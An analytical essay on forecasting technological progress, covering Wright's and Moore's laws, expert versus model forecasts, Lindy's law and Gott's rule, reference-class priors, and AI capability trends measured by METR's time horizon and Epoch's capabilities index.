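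The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. The exponent in Wright's law is then the yearly fall in log cost divided by the yearly rise in log cumulative production, as the engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. In the data that Lafond and colleagues use, the log price of solar modules fell by 0.121 a year and the log of cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, which matches their direct estimate of the exponent. At that rate, the price fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production.

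Lafond and colleagues then tested Wright's law using the actual production of later years, which no real forecaster would know. Even with this advantage, it did only slightly better than Moore's law. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too.

A forecaster who expects production to keep growing as usual can therefore extrapolate from time alone. The two laws give different forecasts when the rate of production changes. If a government doubles its orders for batteries, they should get cheaper sooner under Wright's law but not under Moore's law. The Second World War provided a test because armies ordered equipment for reasons unrelated to its price. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer attributed the wartime fall in costs about equally to growing experience and to the passage of time.

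Forecasters using Wright's law must also decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Even with the same assumed learning rate, forecasts of their cost differ substantially depending on whether makers in different regions, or of different designs, are assumed to learn from one another.

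### Experts against models

The usual alternative to extending a trend is to ask experts on the technology. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected experts' earlier estimates of 2019 costs, used Moore's and Wright's laws to forecast the same costs from older data, and checked both against actual costs.

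The models' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should include the actual cost nine times in ten, and the models' ranges were much more likely to include it than the experts', according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*. The experts were overconfident, and their ranges for 2030 were again generally narrower than the models'. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of other expert forecasts have found the same overconfidence.

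The test covered only six technologies over at most ten years, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the researchers do not think it proves models are better in general. Both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because, as Meng and colleagues suggest, government policies and market forces were transforming the whole energy sector. A model fitted to data from before such a change cannot anticipate it. Farmer and Lafond's longest hindcasts had the opposite bias, so correcting every trend forecast in the same direction would be a mistake.

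Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts who work on a technology, or sell it, may have reasons to expect it to do well.

Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them how a technology works, which engineers know, and use historical data to extrapolate its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, 83 to 100% of the actual costs overlapped with the projected ranges.

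### How the International Energy Agency underestimated solar power

In a well-known failure of expert forecasting, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, underestimated how much solar capacity the world would build. In 2009, when the total was about 23 gigawatts, the IEA expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. Its forecast implied growth of 12% a year, but actual growth was about 40%. The main scenarios in the IEA's annual outlooks repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off or falling, while actual installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 140 in 2020.

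The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. They show what would follow if governments kept to particular policies, and many governments later adopted stronger ones. This is a fair defence of any single outlook, but it doesn't explain why the IEA kept making the same mistake after several years of evidence. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many cost projections are also still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

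Extending the trend would have been much more accurate in 2009, but it can also be wrong. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar energy kept growing at its historical rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They compared this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels generated 16% of the world's electricity by 2050. In 2024 solar panels supplied about 7% of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extended trend was far too high. The IEA's scenario looks too low, since solar power's share of electricity would need to grow by only about 3% a year to reach 16% by 2050.

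Forecasts of solar deployment and solar costs need different kinds of caution. Solar's share of the energy supply cannot exceed 100%, and its growth usually slows long before that as the best sites fill up and the grid needs power for hours without sun. The cost of a solar module has no such obvious limit until it approaches the cost of its materials.

### Sudden jumps

A random walk allows for good and bad years, but it makes huge one-year advances practically impossible. For solar modules, a century of progress at the usual drift would cut the price by a factor of about 22,000. A price cut that large in one year would take a shock of more than 60 standard deviations.

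Yet jumps of that relative size have happened in other kinds of trend. AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for them, as Katja Grace reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The group found ten well-documented jumps, each worth more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate:

| Event | Date | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure |
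| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of the largest ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest suspension bridge span |
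| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1958 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction |

The last of these shows how the measure works. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. The record temperature rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 in 1986, an average of 0.41 a year. The new compound worked at 93 kelvin, an increase of 58 that would have taken about 140 years at the old rate.

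The group was looking for jumps, so ten in 37 trends is not a base rate. The list is more useful for showing what the cases have in common. In several, a new kind of technology was applied to an existing task, as when cables replaced ships for carrying messages. In others, such as the Great Eastern and the bridge, somebody decided to build a much bigger version of something familiar. All ten cases are records, which a single project can break.

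An industry's average cost is much harder to change in one year than the best performance achieved, because factories have to adopt the new method and customers have to buy the result. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of extreme shocks in their cost data. Nuclear weapons brought an advance in explosive energy per kilogram equal to thousands of years of earlier progress, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. Forecasters can therefore treat jumps in cost as rare, but they should allow more room for unexpectedly large gains in the best performance, particularly if a different technology could compete on the same measure.

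### Which predictions failed

Forecasts of whether a capability will exist have done worse than forecasts of cost. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright found in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (2002) that fewer than half of them had arrived on time, although about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

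Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted home computers and pocket phones, but were wrong about human hibernation, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing and communications. Chips kept getting cheaper and better, so a device that was possible but expensive in 1967 became affordable within a few decades. Hibernation had no such trend behind it, so nobody could have said how far away it was.

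The scoring involved judgement because many of the predictions were vague, such as "Some control of weather". But the gap between computing and everything else is too wide to blame on that alone. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds a similar weakness in a more recent set of predictions, the breakthrough technologies chosen by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. It rates these predictions as poor and suggests that the magazine may have paid too much attention to new science. It recommends watching components that are already improving rapidly, such as computer chips, and asking which products they will soon make practical.

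## What should a forecaster assume when a trend's causes are unknown?

Watching components that are already improving makes sense only if they will keep improving, and no amount of past data can prove that they will. The philosopher David Hume explained why in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). We can't justify expecting the future to resemble the past by pointing out that it always has, because that argument already assumes the past is a guide to the future. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, and they haven't agreed on an answer.

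Hindcasts can't establish that a trend will continue either, because relying on them means assuming that technologies will keep behaving as they did in the past. Refusing to predict doesn't avoid the problem, because a company that delays building a factory until it knows future prices is also making a bet. A forecaster therefore needs a starting probability, even if she knows only how long a trend has lasted.

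### Laplace's rule and Gott's

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out such a probability in 1774. Suppose a trend has the same unknown chance p of continuing each year, and every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first. The average of p^n over all those values is 1/(n + 1), which is the chance of an unbroken run of n years. Dividing the chance of a run of n + m years by the chance of a run of n gives

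chance of m more years after n = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With m = 1, this is a case of Laplace's rule of succession. A trend that has lasted seven years has an 8 in 10 chance of lasting two more, or a 20% chance of ending. Counting in months instead gives an 85/109 chance of lasting, or a 22% chance of ending. As the periods get shorter, the chance of ending approaches 2/9, or 22.2%.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, reached the same result without dividing time into periods. If there is nothing special about the moment when someone observes a process, she is equally likely to be at any point in its life. Let T be its age. The process ends within a further x years only if its total life is less than T + x, which means that she is seeing it after more than T/(T + x) of its life has passed. The chance of that is

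chance of ending within x years = x / (T + x)

Setting x equal to T gives 50%, so a process has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, which is Lindy's law. The rule also gives a 50% chance that the remaining life is between a third of the present age and three times that age, and a 95% chance that it is between 1/39 and 39 times that age. Gott first tried the idea in 1969 on the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. The 50% range for its remaining life was two years and eight months to 24 years, and the Wall came down 20 years later.

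The mean remaining life is infinite because a few processes last extremely long. If no process could last more than another 100 years, the mean for a seven-year-old process would be 19 years. With a limit of 1,000 years, it would be 35 years.

Some versions of Lindy's law use the mean instead of the median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the law to signals from alien civilisations, assumes that the mean remaining life is proportional to the present age. If the mean remaining life equals the present age, T, the chance of surviving another x years is (T/(T + x))². A seven-year-old process then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is 2.9 years. People often state the law as "about as long again on average", which could refer to either the mean or the median.

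### Seven years of scaling

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied the law to AI in May 2026. He noted that most people date the scaling era from 2019. In this era, developers have improved models largely by training them with more data and computing power. He argued that if the causes were a complete mystery, we should expect the trend to last about another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two. The 22% comes from Gott's formula, 2/(7 + 2), so he is using the median version of the law. He thinks anyone who expects AI to stop short of some worrying level should either present a model of what drives progress or explain why Lindy's law isn't their default.

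The same default gives the trend a 42% chance of ending within five years, so anyone who is confident that it will last until 2031 also needs a model. The default is also little help in predicting what AI will be able to do, because its 50% range for a seven-year-old trend runs from 2⅓ to 21 more years. If performance doubled every year, it would improve about fivefold over the shorter period and two-million-fold over the longer one.

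The result also depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander could have started in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest and researchers turned to deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Another possible start is April 2024, when model capabilities began to improve faster according to an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

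| Trend | Start | Age in October 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid improvement in computing | About 1940 | 86 years | 2% | 5% |
| Progress through deep learning | 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 26% |
| Progress through scaling | 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| Faster rise in Epoch's index | April 2024 | 2.5 years | 44% | 67% |

These chances are compatible because they concern different events. The trend since 2024 could end with AI returning to its earlier pace, in which case it might still be improving quickly, or with AI speeding up again. The last row is about whether AI will keep its current rate, while the row for deep learning is closer to whether AI will keep getting better. Alexander's own explanation of the law counts from the last time a trend changed shape, so if Epoch is right about 2024, his default for the current rate should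 be 44%.

The unit used to measure a trend's age can matter even more than the start date. *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), applies Gott's rule to humanity by counting births instead of years, because the population has grown so much. A forecaster could likewise measure a technology's age by the total research that has gone into it. If research effort doubles every year, the total roughly quadruples in two years, and Gott's rule gives a 75% chance that the trend ends in that time.

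### Dogs, geysers and world leaders

Gott's rule predicts how long anything will last from its age alone. The statistician Steven Goodman was among the critics who wrote to *Nature* about it in 1994, and the physicist Carlton Caves later used dogs to illustrate the objection. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) describes how in 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department, six of which were more than ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. By his own rule, Gott should have expected to win $3,000 overall. Gott declined because he didn't bet, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

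Gott also said that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. Caves agrees that about half the dogs alive at any moment are in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't give a 14-year-old dog a 50% chance of reaching 28. Once the age is known, the prediction depends on how long dogs generally live. Gott's rule is right for a known age only if half the things that reach that age go on to reach twice it.

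This weakens the best-known test of the rule. Gott, in *Space Longevity*, reports that his 95% range was correct for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, with one case undecided. He included every leader, however long they had governed, so Caves's argument implies that the rule should do well on the group as a whole. The result does not show that the rule works for a leader who has already governed for 30 years, or for a seven-year-old trend.

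Some tests are unfair to the rule instead. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* looks at the wheeled changing huts that swimmers used from about 1735 to the early 1920s. It finds that doubling the time they had been in use would have predicted their total lifespan to within 25% for only about a quarter of that period. The same is true of anything that ends, because doubling its age is that accurate only between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through its life. The rule's wide ranges are more useful than its single best guess.

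*How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), by the philosophers Monton and Kierland, defends the weaker claim that age is often some evidence of how long a process will last. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and comes across two that are spouting, one that began ten minutes ago and one that began years ago. She would be much more surprised to see the older one stop while she watched. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that people without data should collect some instead of applying a formula. Monton and Kierland reply that the visitor may still need an estimate in the meantime, and that a geyser's age is data.

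This works because a trend's age is evidence of what kind of trend it is. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect can arise even if nothing gets sturdier as it ages. Suppose half of all new trends have a 5% chance of ending each year, whatever their age, and the other half have a 40% chance. A new trend of unknown type has a 22.5% chance of ending in its first year. After seven years, 96% of the surviving trends are those with the 5% chance, so a survivor of unknown type has only a 6.3% chance of ending in the next year.

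Caves accepts that Gott's rule is the best bet when nobody can identify a relevant timescale, such as the lifespan of a dog. Monton and Kierland accept that knowing such a timescale should change the estimate. Caves disagrees with them mainly about how often people lack this knowledge. A forecaster could try to find out what share of technology trends that lasted seven years went on to last fourteen.

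Gott's rule is also less reliable if the trend itself attracts the forecaster's attention. Gott warns against using it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. Someone who started to study AI because progress had just sped up is in a similar position. The trend would have been young when she first saw it whether it would last three years or thirty, so she can infer little from its youth about how long it will continue.

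### Many futures fit the same past

People who agree that a trend will continue may still disagree about what continuing it means. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, no relation to Gott's critic, gave an example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalization implies that emeralds nobody examines until after the date will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue.

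Goodman's definition is contrived, but the same difficulty can arise with ordinary curves. One example is the largest number of regions a circle can be divided into by drawing straight lines between every pair of points on its edge. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which looks like doubling. But six points give 31, and ten give 256, half the 512 that doubling would predict. A forecaster with only the first five values could not have told this pattern from doubling, even though those values are exact.

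Goodman thought people should prefer to extend categories, such as green, that have served them well in earlier predictions. Forecasters do something similar when they draw straight lines on logarithmic scales, since many past technologies improved at roughly constant percentage rates. This is a reason to try an exponential first, but it comes from other technologies, not from data on the new one.

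### Is extrapolation evidence without a cause?

A stronger complaint is that extending a trend without explaining it is not evidence at all. The physicist David Deutsch argued in a 2009 lecture that people who predict a trend will continue, but have no good explanation for it, might as well say that a wizard did it.

Extrapolations can contradict each other. Suppose a company's revenue rises from $100 million to $30 billion in three years. At that rate it would reach $9 trillion three years later and $2.7 quadrillion three years after that, more than 20 times the output of the whole world economy today. A forecaster who also extends the trend in world output, which grows by a few per cent a year, has to give up one of the two forecasts. The forecaster can tell which one by understanding how companies earn money, but not from the graphs alone.

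Deutsch's complaint still goes too far. Willow bark had relieved many patients' pain before anyone could explain why, and that record was a good reason to give it to the next patient. A regular pattern is evidence that some cause is at work, though it doesn't show when that cause will stop. Farmer and Lafond used no information about causes in their hindcasts, yet they could calculate realistic ranges of error from them.

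Causal accounts also tend to leave out part of what sustains a trend. Forecasters can usually name the current method and its limits, but they find it harder to allow for methods nobody has tried yet or for how strongly people want to find them. A Londoner in 1850 who thought light was getting cheaper because of better gas lamps would have expected the price to stop falling when gas lamps stopped improving. Alexander gives the example of the United Nations, which repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off in countries where they kept falling.

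*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes a similar failure in AI. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on whether a programmer could write suitable rules for every contingency. That was a reasonable account of ordinary software. Within a decade, neural networks had learned from data to do many tasks for which no programmer could have written the rules.

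These cases show that explanations are often incomplete, but not that trends usually outlast them. Alexander's list contains only forecasters who predicted a levelling-off too early. A list of people who predicted continued growth just before it stopped would include anyone who extended the trend in processor clock speeds in 2004. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would have to collect predictions of both kinds before knowing how they turned out.

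### Combining several reference classes

Forecasters who can't decide which past cases are comparable can use several sets of cases. In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, did this to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined roughly as AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He called his starting probabilities semi-informative priors because he based them on some history but deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to be to AGI.

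In the simplest version, each year since AI research began in 1956 counts as one attempt to build AGI. Laplace's original rule would imply a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurd. Davidson instead chose a first-year chance of 1/F by looking at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that scientists were seriously trying to develop, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He then updated it for the years without success:

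chance of success within m years after n failures = m / (F − 1 + n + m)

Davidson's preferred first-year chance was 1 in 300. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4%. He also counted attempts by the number of researchers and the amount of computing power. Both were growing quickly, which meant more attempts in the same years and a higher estimate. His overall estimate was about 8% by 2036 (range 1 to 18%) and about 20% by 2100 (range 5 to 35%). These figures leave out everything that AI systems have learned to do, so they are now more interesting as an example of the method than as a forecast.

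A forecaster can use the same formula to estimate when a trend will end. Suppose a trend has lasted seven years and the forecaster finds three reference classes equally plausible for it. In the first class, one in five trends ends in its first year. In the second, one in ten does, and in the third, one in thirty.

| Chance of ending in first year | Chance of lasting 7 years | Weight after 7 years | Chance of ending in next 2 years |
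|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 36% | 21% | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 56% | 32% | 11% |
| 1 in 30 | 81% | 47% | 5% |

The weights change because a trend that has lasted seven years is more likely to belong to a class whose trends last. The combined chance that the trend ends within two years is 9%, less than half of Alexander's 22%. But if the reference classes came from databases that leave out short-lived trends, all three first-year chances and the combined figure would be too low.

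### When knowledge of causes should override the default

Laplace knew that his rule was only for people who lacked a better explanation. He calculated that if the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, the odds that it would rise again were 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what makes it rise. Technology forecasters can also know some of the causes of a trend. If a company has nearly finished a factory that will double the world's output of a type of battery, output will probably rise next year, even if the trend is only a few months old.

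A forecaster who knows of a limit should expect the trend to end sooner than Lindy's law suggests. For example, suppose a disease on an island of 4,000 people has doubled its total cases every week for ten weeks, reaching 1,024. Lindy's law gives it an even chance of doubling for another ten weeks, but just two more doublings would require 4,096 people.

Erdil argues that forecasters should also rely on causes when AI cannot yet do a task at all, because there is no trend to extend. In 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of AI's abilities that didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions, all of which became important within a decade. Erdil thinks extrapolation works better for tasks that AI can already do to some extent.

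For human-level AI, Erdil starts from the fact that evolution produced the human brain. He assumes that finding equally good algorithms will take somewhere between the computing power developers had already used, perhaps 10^30 operations, and a rough upper limit for evolution of 10^45. He gives each tenfold step in between an equal chance of being the one that succeeds. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly above 10% because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power. The brain supplies the limits, but the equal chances between them are as much a guess as Gott's rule. If developers had used only 10^26 operations, which Erdil also considers possible, the 20% would be 16%.

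Most causal arguments are less decisive than the ones about the sunrise or an island running out of people to infect. A forecaster can treat them as evidence and adjust the default according to how reliable such arguments have been. The 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is the same as odds of 2 to 7. Suppose experts had warned of an approaching limit for 60% of the trends that ended within two years and 40% of those that continued. A new warning would then be 1.5 times as likely for a trend about to end as for one that will continue, so it would raise the odds to 3 to 7, or 30%. If experts had warned of a limit for only 5% of the trends that continued, a new warning would raise the chance from 22% to 77%.

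## How do the trends in AI compare with those of other technologies?

Forecasters mostly rely on two measures of how fast AI is improving, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. Unlike the long series for light and nails, however, neither measures output per unit of cost.

### The time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR built the version it used until the autumn of 2026:

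1. METR collected 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempted each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times, so it used an expert's figure.
3. Each AI model attempted the tasks several times without help.
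4. METR fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures.

The curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, a reflects the model's ability and b shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a is 3, b is 0.5 and t is in minutes. The model then has an even chance at 64 minutes, but an 80% chance only at about 9 minutes. Two people can therefore quote very different horizons for one model and both be right.

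METR does not use release dates in this calculation, so exponential growth is not built into it. The growth appears only when the horizons are plotted by release date.

The table combines data from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR's later measurements, and scores that Epoch AI published up to September 2026. The ECI figure for Claude Mythos Preview is an unofficial estimate, and Todd thinks it is slightly too high (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

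| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 161 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | 167 |

The last horizon in the table comes from a new and longer set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes this horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months from The Information, a technology news site. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon in the table grew 11-fold in the 13 months after GPT-5, doubling every 3.7 months. METR originally estimated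 a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to early 2025.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Epoch's index combines many of them (37 in the spring of 2026, according to Todd). Anson Ho and colleagues explained the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They give each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, then choose the values that best fit all the scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a third model took both of their tests.

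The resulting scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Percentage differences between scores are therefore meaningless. GPT-6 Astra scored 11% higher than GPT-5, but if Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the difference would be 34%.

Epoch estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The change is larger at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff examined the company's unpublished data and found that its own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that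 this may exaggerate the real gain, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The index and the time horizon roughly agree. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Real World vs the Graphs* is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 4.3 months. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would provide, because both rely on tasks that a computer can score.

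### The price of a fixed level of capability

Price allows a closer comparison with older technologies, but estimates for AI differ by a factor of five or more. In early 2025 Epoch tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached each of several chosen scores on six benchmarks. (A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies charge by the token.) Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

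In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole benchmark and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This can differ from the fall in price per token, partly because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls 50-fold but a model uses ten times as many tokens, the cost of the task falls only fivefold. Customers pay for the whole task, so the lower estimate of 5 to 10 is the better guide to improvement.

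Even that estimate includes more than better technology, because competition can force companies to accept smaller profits and chips get cheaper. After trying to remove both effects, Gundlach and colleagues attributed a factor of about three a year to better algorithms. Developers can also train a small model to do well on a known benchmark without making it as useful as the larger model it appears to match.

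Spending on AI has risen while the price of a given capability has fallen. Median use of AI agents among OpenAI's researchers was worth just over $600 a day at customer prices in mid-August 2026, according to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). iXBT reports that it had reached about $2,400 by October. Like cheaper computing, but unlike cheaper nails, cheaper AI seems to be creating new uses. An AI company's staff are an extreme example, though, because they don't pay those prices.

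### Beside the fastest technologies on record

All these rates are much higher than the 1 to 2.5% a year typical of watches, pistols and nails. The table shows them as yearly multiples, beside the fastest series for other technologies.

| Technology | Measure | Period | Multiple per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 1.4× |
| Transistors | Transistors per dollar | Average trend | 1.6× |
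| Fastest of 1,757 patent domains | Estimated performance | – | 3.3× |
| Human genome sequencing | Genomes per dollar | 2007–2011 | 5.5× |
| Human genome sequencing | Genomes per dollar | 2011–2015 | 1.6× |
| AI | Benchmark runs per dollar at a fixed score | To 2025 | 5–10× |
| AI | 50% time horizon | 2019–early 2025 | 3.3× |
| AI | 50% time horizon | 2025–2026 | About 10× |

Genome sequencing is the closest match to AI. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $7.1 million in October 2007, $7,700 four years later and $1,200 four years after that. A new generation of machines caused the steep initial drop, and once laboratories had switched to them, progress returned to roughly the pace of computer chips. Anyone who extrapolated from the first four years would have predicted a cost of about $8 in 2015. The cost still fell sixfold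 in the second four years, so the trend continued, but much more slowly.

Time horizons can't be compared directly with prices, because an extra hour of task length, unlike an extra lumen-hour of light, need not represent the same improvement at every point. Suppose a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. Its time horizon has grown tenfold and its error rate has fallen tenfold, but its accuracy has risen by only 0.9 percentage points. Akshit Sinha and colleagues used a similar argument in 2025 to explain how shrinking gains in accuracy could produce exponential growth in task length.

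The horizon also leaves out cost, a weakness it shares with airspeed records. A model that completes a week-long task for $10 scores the same as one that does it for $10,000.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good scale. Saying that a new model is a "big leap", or that progress is exponential, requires a unit that represents the same amount of improvement at every point on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Benchmark scores can usually rank models but cannot supply such a unit. If he is right, AI data can support the claim that models are getting better, but any claim about how fast they are improving applies only to a particular measure.

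### An early test: the sigmoid of 2026

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data did not support exponential growth. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-curve:

horizon = ceiling × σ(c × date + d), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025. On this kind of curve, the ceiling is twice the height at the inflection point. At the time, METR measured time horizons of between one and a half and two hours for the best models of mid-2025, so the curve implied a ceiling of three to four hours.

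Ge and colleagues measured fit by squared error in the horizon itself. By that measure, the S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, typically missing by about 5 minutes rather than 18. But this measure gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing a 4-minute horizon by 20% produces a squared error of 0.64, while missing a 160-minute horizon by 20% produces one of 1,024, which is 1,600 times as large. The fit therefore mostly described the models of 2025, whose horizons had been rising by similar numbers of minutes.

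METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, where both misses would count equally. This is more suitable here because the uncertainty in a horizon grows roughly in proportion to its length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in different ways is unfair. For example, one of their more flexible exponential models can reproduce METR's simple exponential almost exactly, yet its typical miss was 54 minutes because they fitted it to the success rates on individual tasks rather than to the horizons.

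They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained models to reason through a problem before answering. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model:

horizon = g₁ × base × (1 + g₂ × reasoning)

The last term, for reasoning ability, is zero for a model that doesn't reason. Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, AI progress seemed to stay exponential only because reasoning ability took off as growth in base ability slowed.

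A theorem generalises the idea. It multiplies k S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

f(x) = σ(x − s) × σ(x − 2s) × … × σ(x − ks), with s at least 2

Each curve adds one unit to the growth rate of f well before its inflection point, and almost nothing well after it. With three curves, f at first grows like e³ˣ. Its growth rate then falls to about two, then one, then towards zero as the curves pass their inflection points. Ge and colleagues prove bounds on f at each stage, including that, after the last inflection point, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

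The proof is sound, but the plateau follows from assuming a finite number of components. The product of any fixed number of curves that level off must also level off. If researchers keep adding components, as lamp makers kept inventing new lamps, the theorem does not show when growth will end. Ge and colleagues say their model predicts a plateau unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge whether to expect one. The theorem also implies that growth slows from the first inflection point onwards, but METR's measurements show it speeding up after 2024.

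The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, already had a measured horizon of about five hours in January, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its 95% range, 5.3 hours, was above the curve's ceiling. METR had meanwhile changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by more than half, but a change of that size is too small to explain the gap.

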